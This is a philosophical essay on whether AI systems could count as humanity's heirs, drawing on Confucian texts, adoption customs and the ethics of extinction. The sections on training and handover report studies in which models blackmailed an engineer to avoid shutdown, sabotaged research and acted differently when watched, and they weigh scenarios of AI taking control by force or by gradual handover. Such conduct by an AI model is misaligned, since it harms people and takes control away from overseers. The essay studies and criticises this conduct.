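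The alien reader fails this test more clearly, because it existed before it found our library. Prions are misfolded proteins that make other proteins fold the same way. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this is reproduction, because the prion only reshapes a protein that already existed. Our books might likewise change the alien a great deal without making it our offspring.

The alien might still do better than a language model on acquired likeness. It could study us as seriously as Cheng Hao studied Mencius, and take up our work. Anyone who says AI is our heir because it learned from human writing must either say the same of this alien or accept that making or raising the successor also matters.

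### Whether training passes on character

Developers now have some evidence about acquired likeness, because they test whether a model shows the character they tried to teach it in situations it did not train on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier tests had put models into fictional dilemmas where they could protect themselves or reach a goal by doing something wrong. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

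The researchers first trained the model on about ten thousand examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this material, about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), it fell to about 1 percent.

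Training on only 3 million tokens of a quite different kind produced the same improvement. In these conversations a user faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the model never practised resisting temptation itself. The model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour than models trained on examples like the test. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude compare each draft answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and rewrite the answer to fit. Without this step the rate was 19 percent.

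In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This combination cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later training with rewards.

This supports the idea that a model can acquire a character by being taught. Teaching the model reasons carried over to new situations better than showing it examples of good conduct. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice it was trained on. Like the fathers whom Mencius warned against teaching their own sons, it did not follow its own advice, but training on that advice still improved it.

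The experiments also show that a model can resemble human writing without resembling what people hope to pass on. Kutasov and colleagues think that the bad behaviour came largely from the first stage of training, on ordinary text. When the model met a situation that its safety training had not covered, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. If they are right, the model blackmailed people partly because it had absorbed our culture. A description of a character better than that of most of its human "parents" improved its behaviour.

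The model learned the lesson only partly, however. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It also gave different answers depending on whether someone asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model is not fully attached to the character. They also warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations and cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

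Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less hopeful picture from the same company seven months later. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team has been investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell whether a model has acquired a character or only behaves as if it had when watched.

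The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training improved a test score and little else, and their successes came from choosing the material carefully. But a son whose good character depended on what name people called him would not reassure his parents much. Current language models have acquired some likeness to what their makers want, but nobody knows how much of it would last without supervision.

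The question is harder for a model that learned mainly from other AIs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 find ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, out of other models. It read the literature, then proposed, tested and refined methods. Its best methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving it the humans' ideas to start from did not help.

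So an AI can be a better teacher than people, at least when it can measure its success. But in this experiment people had built the benchmarks that defined success. If AIs also chose the standards, each generation of models could move a little further from what people meant, without anyone being able to notice. A later model could still consult human writings, as Cheng Hao did, but only if its goals led it to do so.

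### Filial feeling and the heir's role

The remaining test is whether an AI system would take up an heir's duties. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this is very unlikely, as they explain in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, they argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason is that filial feeling has an unusual evolutionary history. Almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but in very few species do the young look after their parents. Humans have large brains and long childhoods, and they live in groups where older children can help with younger ones. Grandparents can pass on knowledge and care for grandchildren. People who kept their parents alive therefore helped their own relatives survive, and cultures that encouraged this also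 had an advantage. None of this is likely to apply to an AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not expect a model to acquire human feelings from its training text. They think it will end up with preferences related to ours only in some strange and complicated way.

Mencius says in 7A15 that even infants in arms know to love their parents, and his account of moral growth depends on people having a natural sprout of virtue to cultivate. If an AI system has no such sprout, there is nothing for his method to cultivate.

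Xunzi, Mencius's great opponent within the Confucian school, argued that human nature is bad and that people become good through teachers and ritual. He says that a hungry son who lets his father eat first, or a tired son who works in his father's place, is going against his nature but still following the way of a filial son, because he has learned it. If Xunzi is right, a successor can learn the role of an heir without having any natural love for its parents to begin with.

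Kutasov and colleagues taught a model to behave differently in situations it had not practised, which gives this reply some support. An heir's duties are also largely a matter of conduct, and families judged him mainly by whether he kept up the offerings, looked after the graves, finished what his father began and found an heir of his own.

But Xunzi's reply may not extend to AI systems. He compared teaching to straightening wood with steam and pressure, which works because wood bends. His pupils were people who wanted praise and feared disgrace, and their parents and neighbours would go on correcting them all their lives. It is unclear what would hold an AI system to its role once it was more powerful than its teachers.

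Yudkowsky and Soares add that successfully teaching an AI to love its parents might be worse than failing. They compare training with natural selection, which shaped humans to reproduce but left them caring mostly about things that used to go with reproduction. The AI could similarly end up caring about something that only resembles filial duty. It might keep people alive against their will, or stop them from having children and make the last generation comfortable while it took the rest of the universe for itself.

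Zengzi's son illustrates this problem, since he presumably thought he was doing his duty when he nourished only his father's mouth and body. An AI that kept the last humans comfortable but childless would make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

A language model can already write a family history or look after an archive of a dead person's letters. But it does so because someone asked it to, and that person is the one fulfilling the duty to honour the dead, just as a man who hires a cook for the ancestral feast is still the one offering it. A model would be acting as an heir only if it continued this work with no one to ask for it. No current system has been in that position, so the table marks this duty as disputed.

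### Counting generations

An heir comes after someone, so a line needs a way to tell one generation from the next. Chinese families took this seriously. The Liu lineage, for example, penalized adopting a kinsman of the wrong generation. With AI systems, it is often unclear what should count as an individual, let alone a generation.

A company may run many thousands of copies of one model at once. These could count as thousands of siblings or as a single individual in many places. Botanists have a similar problem with plants that spread by growing. A forest of quaking aspens may be hundreds of trunks on one root system, and Godfrey-Smith notes that every Red Delicious apple tree comes from cuttings of a single tree in Iowa. Some biologists count all such plants as one individual that has grown. The ecologist Daniel Janzen described genetically identical dandelions that grow from one another's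 seeds as a very large tree without a trunk.

Godfrey-Smith rejects the general rule that duplicates count as one individual, because bacteria that divide without mutating would then never reproduce, although they plainly evolve. He counts each particular thing separately, even if it is a duplicate. Each running copy of a model might then be an individual, but most would last for only one conversation and leave nothing behind. Copies that leave no descendants would not form a line, however many there were.

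It seems more natural to treat each new version of a model as a generation. But developers make some versions by training an existing model further, which is more like educating one person than producing another. They make others by starting from random numbers and training on text that earlier models wrote. Such a model resembles its predecessors without containing any part of them. It is their student, or their offspring in the way that one retrovirus is the offspring of another. The table therefore describes a model trained mainly by AIs as reproduced from other AIs. Its nearest ancestors in Godfrey-Smith's sense, if it has any, are not human.

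Version numbers do not establish what counts as a generation of AI systems, because companies choose them partly for marketing. If they did, Claude would have gone through at least five generations between Claude 4 in May 2025 and Claude 5.2 in November 2026. Mencius expected a good man's influence to last five generations, which take more than a century in a human family.

The order of generations can also be unclear. In the advice experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was retrained on material it had written. A Chinese genealogist would have had to record the model either as its own teacher or as the parent of a retrained model that differed from it only by training on a few million tokens of advice.

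## Whether the duty to have heirs applies to humanity as a whole

Even if an AI system could pass every test of heirship, humanity may not need an heir. To argue from a son's duty to have heirs in 4A26 that humanity must not die out, one has to make three changes. Humanity, or everyone now alive, replaces the son. Somebody replaces the parents, although humanity as a whole has none. And the separate duties that millions of sons owe to their own parents become a single duty that everybody shares.

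### Many lines and one species

Suppose the only people left in the world are a thousand families on an island. In 999 of them, the sons decide not to marry. The sons of the remaining family, the Li, marry the other families' daughters and have many children, whose descendants fill the island after dropping the old Chinese rule against marrying someone with the same surname. Humanity is in no danger, but 999 family lines have ended. Mencius would blame the sons who ended them, and they could not excuse themselves by pointing to the Li's many children.

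Humanity could also die out even if every man did his duty. On Zhao Qi's account, a man does his duty if he marries and has a son. If every couple had one son and no daughters, every father would have an heir, but none of the heirs could find a wife. China had a milder form of this imbalance under the one-child policy, with its surplus of boys.

Family lines also end all the time without any threat to humanity. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied how often this happens mathematically in the 1870s, because Galton wanted to know why so many distinguished surnames had disappeared. Suppose a population stays the same size and each man has on average one son who grows up, with the number varying by chance (following a Poisson distribution). A man's line has ended if he had no such sons or if all their lines have ended. So if a share *q* of lines ends within *n* generations, the share that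 ends within *n* + 1 is *e* to the power *q* − 1. Without adoption, about 37 percent of lines end in the first generation, 53 percent within two and 84 percent within ten, even though the population stays the same size.

A duty to keep humanity going would therefore require much less of most people than 4A26 does, because other people's children would satisfy it. A particular couple would have to have children only if too few others were having them. For the last couple on Earth, the two duties would require the same thing.

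### Restoring other people's lines

Some Confucian texts make people responsible for family lines other than their own. The best known is *Analects* 20.1 (Eno, *The Analects of Confucius*, 2015). In it, Yao warns Shun that if the people within the four seas fall into hardship, Heaven's gift to the ruler will end forever. Later in the chapter, good rulers revive destroyed states, continue broken family lines, and bring back able men who have withdrawn from public life. People everywhere then give these rulers their hearts.

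Here the duty falls on a ruler, and the family lines he saves may belong to his defeated enemies. The Zhou founders, for example, gave land to the families they had overthrown. Rulers did this partly for political reasons. The *Doctrine of the Mean* lists continuing broken family lines among the ways for a king to treat the feudal lords, who were more likely to stay loyal if they trusted him to preserve their houses.

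But this is still not a duty to humanity. The Zhou kings had plenty of subjects, so a king who cared only about the survival of the species would have had no reason to look for an heir to a fallen house. If anything, 20.1 supports keeping many separate lines alive. Restoring a line also requires somebody to do it, and nobody would be left if humanity itself had died out. Machines that grew new people from stored embryos would be an exception, because they would be doing for humanity what the Zhou did for the fallen dynasties.

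### Heaven and Earth as parents

Zhang Zai, the eleventh-century philosopher who wanted to "continue the broken learning" of the sages, suggests who humanity's parents might be. He wrote a short essay, later called the *Western Inscription*, for the western window of his lecture hall. In the translation in *Diagram of The Western Inscription*, he calls Heaven his father and Earth his mother. He says that all people come from the same womb as he does, and that all creatures are his companions. To respect the old and care for the weak is to treat them as his own family.

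Zhang takes much of his language from older texts on filial piety. The Korean philosopher T'oegye (1501–1570) points out that Zhang borrows the *Doctrine of the Mean*'s words about carrying on one's parents' undertakings but makes Heaven the parent. Zhang also says that a person who does good "resembles" Heaven and Earth, as a worthy son resembles his father.

Zhang never says that we owe Heaven and Earth descendants, although his view seems to provide what the argument needs by giving everyone the same parents and the same duty to serve them. He cites Shun as a model of filial piety because Shun worked tirelessly until his father was pleased, not because he married to secure an heir. Zhang mentions the childless only once, among the sick, the widowed and others who have nobody to turn to. He calls them his brothers and wants people to help them.

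If humanity died out, Heaven and Earth would still have posterity, because every other living creature is also their child. Zhang says that carrying on their work involves understanding how the universe changes, which no other animal can do, so someone could reply that only humans can do a child's full duty to them. That is a reason to want someone who understands the universe, who need not be human. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhang Zai*, he held that rocks, trees and people are all condensed *qi*, and a machine would be too. If a machine could understand the universe, it would already be a child of Heaven and Earth, and nobody would need to adopt it.

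It is also doubtful whether Heaven and Earth are parents in a sense that creates duties. Hunt (2023), in *Person‑Creating and Filial Piety*, allows that piety can extend beyond the family, to God or to one's country, if we regard them as having created us. But Hunt defines a parent as someone who acts in order to create a person. Causing a person to exist is not enough, or people who buy a farmer's rice would be parents of the farmer's children. Zhang did not believe in a Heaven that controls things. He thought *qi* condenses and disperses by itself, so his Heaven and Earth do not act in order to create people.

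### One root

Other Confucians worried that Zhang had given people a second set of parents. In 3A5, Mencius argues with Yi Zhi, the Mohist who gave his own parents a lavish funeral. In his defence, Yi Zhi cites the Confucian saying that the ancient rulers cared for the people as one cares for a baby. He takes it to mean that we should love everyone equally, but begin with our parents. Mencius asks whether Yi Zhi really believes that people love a brother's child no more than a neighbour's baby. He says that Heaven gives each creature one root, but Yi Zhi gives it two.

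Readers have usually taken the root to mean a person's own parents, or the love that begins with them. On either reading, it is hard to treat Heaven and Earth as a second pair of parents with a separate claim to descendants.

*Counterbalancing Egalitarian Benevolence* (Lee 2010) traces how Zhang's admirers dealt with this problem. Yang Shi, a student of the Cheng brothers, wrote to Cheng Yi that the *Western Inscription* might lead people into the Mohists' mistake. Cheng Yi answered that Zhang taught a single principle with different applications, so people should care about everyone but not to the same degree, whereas the Mohists had two roots. Zhu Xi agreed, and added that although all creatures have Heaven and Earth as parents, each treats only its own parents as parents and only its own young as young. Lu Jiushao told Zhu more bluntly that people are born from their parents and that Heaven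 and Earth have nothing to do with it. In his view, Zhang had exaggerated to make people less selfish.

Zhu Xi still insisted that Heaven and Earth really are our parents, but on his interpretation, a man serves them largely by treating his own relatives as he should. If he owes Heaven any posterity, he provides it by having an heir for his own family, which 4A26 already required.

In *Ambivalence of Family and Disunity of Virtues in Mencius' Political Philosophy*, Jiang (2020) thinks that, despite what Mencius said to Yi Zhi, he himself had two roots: love of family, and the sympathy anyone feels on seeing a stranger's child about to fall into a well. If Jiang is right, a duty to humanity could grow from sympathy and would not need common parents.

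Sympathy would certainly rule out killing everyone, and it would require people to look after the last generation. It gives less support to a duty to have more children, because a child who never exists is never in danger. Jiang also thinks that when the two roots conflict, Mencius sides with the family. When asked what Shun would do as emperor if his father committed murder, Mencius says Shun would give up the throne, carry his father into hiding and never regret losing the realm. Given that answer, it would be strange to base a duty to put the species first on Mencius.

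### What we may owe the dead

The closest modern argument leaves out Heaven and appeals to earlier generations. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, imagine that everyone alive agrees to let humanity end. On some moral views this could not be wrong, because an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. The living have consented, and people who never exist cannot complain. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the dead can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

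1. Suppose a person makes a great sacrifice that duty did not require, reasonably judging that it will enable someone else to achieve a greater good. If the other person then fails to promote that good, he wrongs the one who made the sacrifice.
2. Many of our forebears gave up life, limb or livelihood for the good of posterity, and we have benefited.
3. Some of the good that they made possible still lies in the future, in the lives and achievements of people not yet born.
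4. If we caused human extinction, we would prevent that good and make their sacrifices less worthwhile.
5. So we would wrong them, even if everybody now alive agreed to it.

They support the first premise with a story about Jeff, who needs a new liver. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would feel that Jeff has wronged Michael as well as harmed himself.

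Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects to the first and third premises. Kaczmarek and Beard say that a person who makes a sacrifice entrusts the beneficiary with making the most of it. Finneron-Burns answers that trust needs a prior agreement, which we cannot have with the dead. If a man gives his neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund, and they buy a new kitchen instead, she thinks they have not betrayed him.

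In their reply, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard say the neighbours do betray him but may be justified, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They use "trust" to mean only that he expected the neighbours to respond to moral reasons, whether or not the neighbours had promised anything. This weakens the comparison with Jeff, because he presumably agreed to the transplant, while nobody now alive agreed to benefit from a soldier's death two centuries ago.

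Finneron-Burns also asks who would receive the benefits that extinction prevents. If future people would, the argument assumes that being brought into existence can benefit someone, which many of its intended readers doubt. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they assume this, but say that the people we would wrong are the dead, and that they use the assumption only to measure what a past sacrifice could still achieve. They add that most of us are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war, even though many of us would never have been born if it had happened, which suggests that we think of our own existence as good for us.

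This answer is reasonable, but the argument has two other limits. It covers only people who chose to make a sacrifice for others. Slaves who died building a city made no such choice, so on this account they left nobody a duty to complete their work. The argument also covers only the good that a sacrifice was meant to make possible. Parents who went hungry so that their children could eat may have given no thought to humanity, in which case the survival of other families would not make up for their own descendants dying out.

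Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, doubts that debts to the dead help explain why extinction would be bad. Knutzen points instead to unfinished projects, above all science, which each generation passes on to the next over many lifetimes. It would be a pity to stop halfway, whether or not we owe it to earlier generations to continue. But if humanity ever finished everything worth finishing, this reason to continue would disappear. Knutzen also admits that "humanity's business" is a loose phrase, because a privileged few have done most of the science, sometimes at other people's expense.

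### How this differs from 4A26

Kaczmarek and Beard's account differs greatly from Mencius's on what Shun owed his father, Gusou. As far as we know, Gusou gave up nothing for Shun, and he tried to kill him twice, so on their account Shun would owe him very little. Mencius thought Shun still owed him descendants, because Gusou was his father.

Kaczmarek and Beard also limit what the dead can demand. In their view, nobody has to make a greater sacrifice for his benefactors than they made for him, and a duty to the past should broadly fit a person's long-term interests and idea of a good life. Mencius mentions no such limits. Under Kaczmarek and Beard's limits, a woman who didn't want children could object that raising them would be too great a sacrifice. She could also make past sacrifices more worthwhile by working as a doctor or preventing a war, though neither would count as posterity in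 4A26.

In another respect, Kaczmarek and Beard ask for more than Mencius does. A man who has one suitable heir has posterity, which is all 4A26 requires. Kaczmarek and Beard treat how worthwhile a past sacrifice was as a matter of degree, so it is always better to get more good out of it, although we are not always obliged to.

Their principle also doesn't require the next beneficiaries to be related to the people who made the sacrifice. Michael gave his liver to a stranger. If good lives are all that matters, beings of another kind might serve as beneficiaries just as well as our grandchildren. In their reply, however, Kaczmarek and Beard quote the philosopher Johann Frick, who thinks that much of humanity's value lies in its sense of history, its traditions and the relationships between parents and children. A successor without these would not preserve all of that value.

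### Who could adopt for humanity

If humanity owes someone an heir and an adopted one would do, someone would have to choose the heir. In a Chinese family, it was usually clear who could do this. The father chose, or his widow, or his relatives if both were dead. Humanity has no father or widow to make the choice.

Zhang Zai comes closest to naming someone. He calls the ruler the eldest son (*zongzi*) of Heaven and Earth, and the ministers his stewards. A *zongzi* was the heir of a family's main branch and led its sacrifices. But even on this view the ruler is only everybody's elder brother, and an elder brother had no right to force an heir on younger brothers who could still have sons.

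Mencius says a sovereign may not give away even his own realm (5A5), so he could hardly choose an heir for the whole species. Today nobody holds even the position that Zhang gave the emperor. Sutton argues that AI will inevitably succeed us partly because no government rules all humanity, but that is also a reason to doubt that anyone could appoint AI as our heir.

A unanimous vote would be better, if people could hold one, but Kaczmarek and Beard argue that the dead could have a complaint even when all the living agree. If they are right, the living are like relatives who choose an heir for a dead man. The relatives have to choose because he cannot, but they are supposed to do it for his sake. Some relatives thought of the estate instead, as Tian Tongshi did when he proposed his own son. A company that proposed its own AI system as humanity's heir would be in much the same position as Tian.

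Hunt argues that nobody can be a parent on someone else's behalf, because a parent has to take part in raising the child. Chinese relatives could appoint an heir for a dead man only because the heir filled a place in the family line. A world government could likewise give an AI system a legal position, but could not make everyone on Earth its parent.

Individual families have more freedom because each decides only for its own line. A childless couple could treat an AI system as their heir, leave it their letters and ask it to remember them. But if every family did the same and had no children, humanity would end without anyone having chosen an heir for it.

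## What heirship implies for judging a handover to AI

A handover to AI could turn out in several ways. Every family might make an AI system its heir and have no children. People might keep having children and live alongside AI. AI might take the world from them by force, or govern them while their families carried on. The Confucian views of succession support different verdicts on these outcomes. In the table, "the line" means humanity's line, so under the shared-descent rule an heir has to be human.

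| Outcome | Shared-descent rule | Heirship by nurture | Transmission of the Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans continue alongside AI | The line continues, through human children only | The line continues, perhaps through AI as well | Humans and AI can both carry on the teaching |
| Humans dwindle by choice and AI remains | The line ends | The line continues if people really raised the AI | The teaching may survive, but no family does |
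| AI displaces humans by force | The line ends | The AI is a parricide or a stranger | The AI has not received the Way |
| Humans survive but AI governs | The line continues | The line continues | Acceptable only if the AI rules well and people freely turn to it |

As long as people keep having children, humanity has heirs on any view. The shared-descent rule gives AI systems no place in the line, however useful they are, but it doesn't forbid people to make them. Someone who believes in heirship by nurture could count an AI system as another child if people had raised it as one, and human children would keep their place. Madam Yu argued that the nephew she had raised was still her son after her husband had a boy of his own, but she didn't say that the new boy was any less a son. If heirship comes through transmission of the Way, humans and AI systems could both be heirs, because a teacher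 can have any number of students.

### If people stop having children

Suppose that people gradually choose to have no more children and the last of them dies peacefully. AI systems go on tending the graves, keeping the libraries open and doing research. Under the shared-descent rule, humanity's line has ended despite all this. The *Guliang* commentator judged Zeng the same way, though somebody still put food on the altars there. On the nurture view, the line continues if the last people treated the AI systems as their children and the systems took up an heir's duties. This is the one outcome in which a follower of Dong Zhongshu might accept AI as humanity's only heir. But the companies that make today's models treat them as products, not as children.

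A teaching could survive a handover to AI, as it survived in books until Cheng Hao recovered it. But much of what the sages taught was how to treat parents, children, husbands and wives. AI systems without families could explain this teaching perfectly yet have little opportunity to practise it.

AIs might also change human morality. Forethought, a research organisation, worries that AIs will lock in the moral beliefs of people in the twenty-first century. It argues that if we hand over to AIs at all, they should be ones that think hard about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when those conclusions differ a good deal from current practice. Confucians could sympathise, because Mencius said many things that Confucius had not. But Confucian schools soon disagreed about what the real teaching was. With no people left, only the AIs could judge whether they had developed human morality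 or abandoned it.

Chinese adoption practice does not support the argument that humanity no longer needs children once it has AI heirs. Adoption was a remedy for men who had no son, and nobody thought that a man with a suitable nephew could therefore refuse to marry. The nephew could keep up the sacrifices, but he could not give his uncle a wife or continue his uncle's own body. People who gave up having children because they had an AI heir would be causing the childlessness that the heir was supposed to remedy.

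Japanese families are a harder case, because the head of a house could pass over an incompetent son and adopt an abler man as his heir. The son who was passed over kept his life, and could still marry and have children. An AI successionist could compare humanity to that son, but the custom might then support only putting an AI system in charge of something that people manage badly. It gives no reason why the people should not exist.

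In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could give our lives more meaning. One of his two reasons is that human-like lives would then continue after we die, which he calls a collective afterlife. Human children already provide this. So for this purpose, artificial offspring would matter most if there were going to be no more human beings, which again makes them a remedy.

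However, the comparison with adoption only removes an excuse, and people need an excuse only if they have a duty. If humanity owes nobody an heir, a generation that freely chose to have no children would do no wrong of this kind, with or without AI.

### An heir who kills his parents

If AI killed everyone, the shared-descent rule would again imply that the line had ended. The rule doesn't distinguish a massacre from a peaceful decline, so we need another reason for thinking the massacre worse, though one is easy to find.

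The nurture view does distinguish them. The upbringing that would make an AI system humanity's heir would also make killing the people who raised it parricide, one of the gravest crimes in Chinese law. A system that nobody had raised would be guilty of murder but not parricide, and would have no claim to be an heir.

Transmission of the Way does not seem to excuse a murderous takeover either. Tang and King Wu both overthrew descendants of the sages whose Way they had received, but according to Confucians they were fighting tyrants, and the Zhou founders let the fallen families' lines continue. Mencius also says in 2A2 that Confucius would not have killed one innocent person to gain the empire. An AI that learned from us and then killed billions would resemble Pang Meng, who learned archery from Yi and then killed him.

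In a family, an heir who destroys his parents does not always defeat the purpose of having one. According to the *Zuozhuan*, King Cheng of Chu planned to replace his crown prince, Shangchen, in 626 BCE. Shangchen found out and surrounded the palace with troops. The king asked to eat a dish of bear's paws before he died, but Shangchen refused, and the king hanged himself. In this account, the dead king's eyes would not close when the court gave him an unflattering posthumous name, and closed only when it chose a better one. Shangchen became king, and his son was one of the most powerful rulers of the age. Shangchen could still continue the line because his father would have died eventually anyway, and much of an heir's work begins after his father's death.

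The argument is stronger when applied to humanity. Shangchen belonged to the family, and he left enough of it alive to continue. An AI that killed everyone would kill the children along with the parents. It would be like an adopted son who murders all his brothers to become the only heir, which adoptive parents do not want even if he promises to look after their graves.

### A ruler who is not an heir

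If AI governs but people keep having children, humanity still has heirs under both views of adoption. The royal families that the Zhou overthrew continued this way for centuries, in small states under Zhou rule.

Yao gave Shun his throne, but Yao's own son continued the family. Proof that an AI system would govern better than people would likewise show at most that it deserves to rule. It would not make the system humanity's heir or give human families a reason to make way for it. But the distinction between ruling and continuing a family also helps supporters of AI rule, who can say that humanity would keep its children, as Yao did, and give up only an office.

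Mencius set conditions on this kind of succession. Shun served Yao for many years, then withdrew, and ruled only because people came to him anyway. An AI system could also serve a long trial period and offer to withdraw. But if it already ran the farms, the courts and the army, people would have nobody else to turn to, so their continued obedience would be very little proof that they accepted it. Shun also died, and his successor Yu had to win people's acceptance again. An AI ruler might never die, so even if it met every condition Shun met, that would not justify permanent rule.

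The *Guliang* commentator would be harder to satisfy, since he held that Zeng had perished without knowing it when an outsider took over its sacrifices. He cared about the outsider's surname, not about anyone's freedom, but his account is still the nearest Confucian parallel to a gradual handover in which people delegate one task after another and don't notice when they stop being in charge.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He expects humanity to lose control permanently to an AI that he hopes will be benevolent. He would prefer a different outcome, but he thinks this one is much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who cares very much about freedom, objects that even under a benevolent AI, people would be well looked after but would no longer direct their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy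 would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

One proposal she discusses comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. As she reads him, people should build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it shares their values, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Mencius would also have objected that a company has no right to give everyone's states to an AI, since he said that the king of Yan had no right to give his own state to Zizhi.

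Mencius wanted rulers to feed the people and win their hearts, but he did not expect the people to govern. Under a truly benevolent AI, most people might have about as much say as they would have had under Shun. But a Confucian would miss having important work to do, because the *Doctrine of the Mean* praises sons for carrying forward their parents' undertakings. If AI had taken over every important undertaking, human children could continue their parents' bodies and sacrifices, but little else.

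Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that a handover is a bad plan, but thinks that nearly all the alternatives he has heard are worse or would soon fail. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, people who want to build it and keep control have not yet explained how to do both.

People disagree about whether the companies intend a handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive has denied that he or his company supports one. Williams thinks the writings of Amodei and other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. He cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of people working on AI safety support a handover, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. By Mencius's standard this dislike counts for a great deal, since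 people brought their lawsuits to Shun by choice.

A developer who expected the public to refuse a handover might cite Shun, who married without asking his parents, but the two cases differ in two ways. Shun had no other way to get an heir, while humanity can still have children. His silence also took nothing from his parents that belonged to them, and it gave them grandchildren, whereas a secret handover would take control of the future from the people the developer expected to refuse.

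### The burial figures again

Confucius says in *Mencius* 1A4 that the man who first made burial figures surely had no descendants. This can sound like a warning about AI, because he made likenesses of people and used them, and companies now make systems that talk like people and use them for profit.

The *Book of Rites* gives a fuller version of Confucius's worry. He approved of straw burial figures but called the makers of lifelike ones inhumane, because burying such figures came close to burying living people. Human sacrifice came first, however. Shang kings buried living people with their dead centuries before lifelike figures became common. His worry could still apply to AI, since people who spend all day giving orders to something that answers like a person may start to treat people the same way. Only evidence from people who use AI could show whether this happens.

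The passage also weakens the argument that AI systems are our descendants because they resemble us. In 1A4, the figure's resemblance to a person makes the carver's conduct wrong, but it gives the figure no claim to be his child. Mencius had no reason to consider such a claim, though, because the figures were wood.

Pressing 1A4 much further would be a mistake. Nobody thought that carving a burial figure made a man infertile, and Mencius quoted the remark only to show that harming real people is far worse than misusing a likeness. By the same reasoning, a developer who worries about mistreating a chatbot has a stronger duty to the people who lose their livelihoods to it.

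### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Kinship makes little difference to the verdict on a massacre, which is wrong whoever commits it, or on AI rule, under which human families continue. It could matter most if people died out by choice, because nobody need suffer or die early. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, thinks that it should not matter even then. His argument runs roughly as follows:

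1. We will be able to make artificial minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out our illnesses, cruelty and unreasonable desires, so their lives could be much better than ours.
3. If we can make later generations much better off and it costs us relatively little, we ought to do it, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives would support better artificial ones.
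5. So once this is possible, we should let humanity die out and use the resources for them.

Shiller supports the third premise with a more widely accepted principle, that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves by making future generations much worse off, as we do when we warm the climate. The principle applies even though a different policy would have led to different people being born. He finds no good reason to accept a duty not to lower the well-being of future generations while denying a duty to raise it.

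He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have one another and their "artificial progeny" for company. Nobody would have to give up the right to have children, and he would allow a few small human communities to survive for the sake of diversity. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or only a good and decent thing to do.

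This argument does not depend on calling these beings "progeny". Shiller says it is morally irrelevant that they would be silicon and that we would not give birth to them. If another species had made equally happy minds and offered to send them here, the argument would support making room for them too.

Shiller acknowledges that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can reject a premise. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious. This doubt is a good reason to wait, because on his view it would be a catastrophe to replace people with machines that feel nothing. The doubt would no longer be a good reason if someone found a reliable test for consciousness.

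A more lasting problem concerns the third premise, which requires that the people now alive lose comparatively little. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu argue in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016) that a person's life may go worse without a wider human community to belong to, even one made up mostly of strangers. Sharing in a common human enterprise is part of what gives a life meaning. If so, the last generation could live in great comfort and still lose something important.

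Shiller could reply that this loss is small compared with the happiness of countless future generations. But then almost any loss would be small by comparison, including the loss of everything the last people cared about. The requirement that the loss be small was meant to protect the living, but on this reading it protects hardly anyone.

### Williams and loyalty to humans

Shiller classes our attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The philosopher Bernard Williams defends the attachment in his posthumously published essay *The Human Prejudice* (2008). He agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks this doesn't count against us, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. He argues that human beings matter more to us, and that we have only our own values to judge by. When we hear that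 people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

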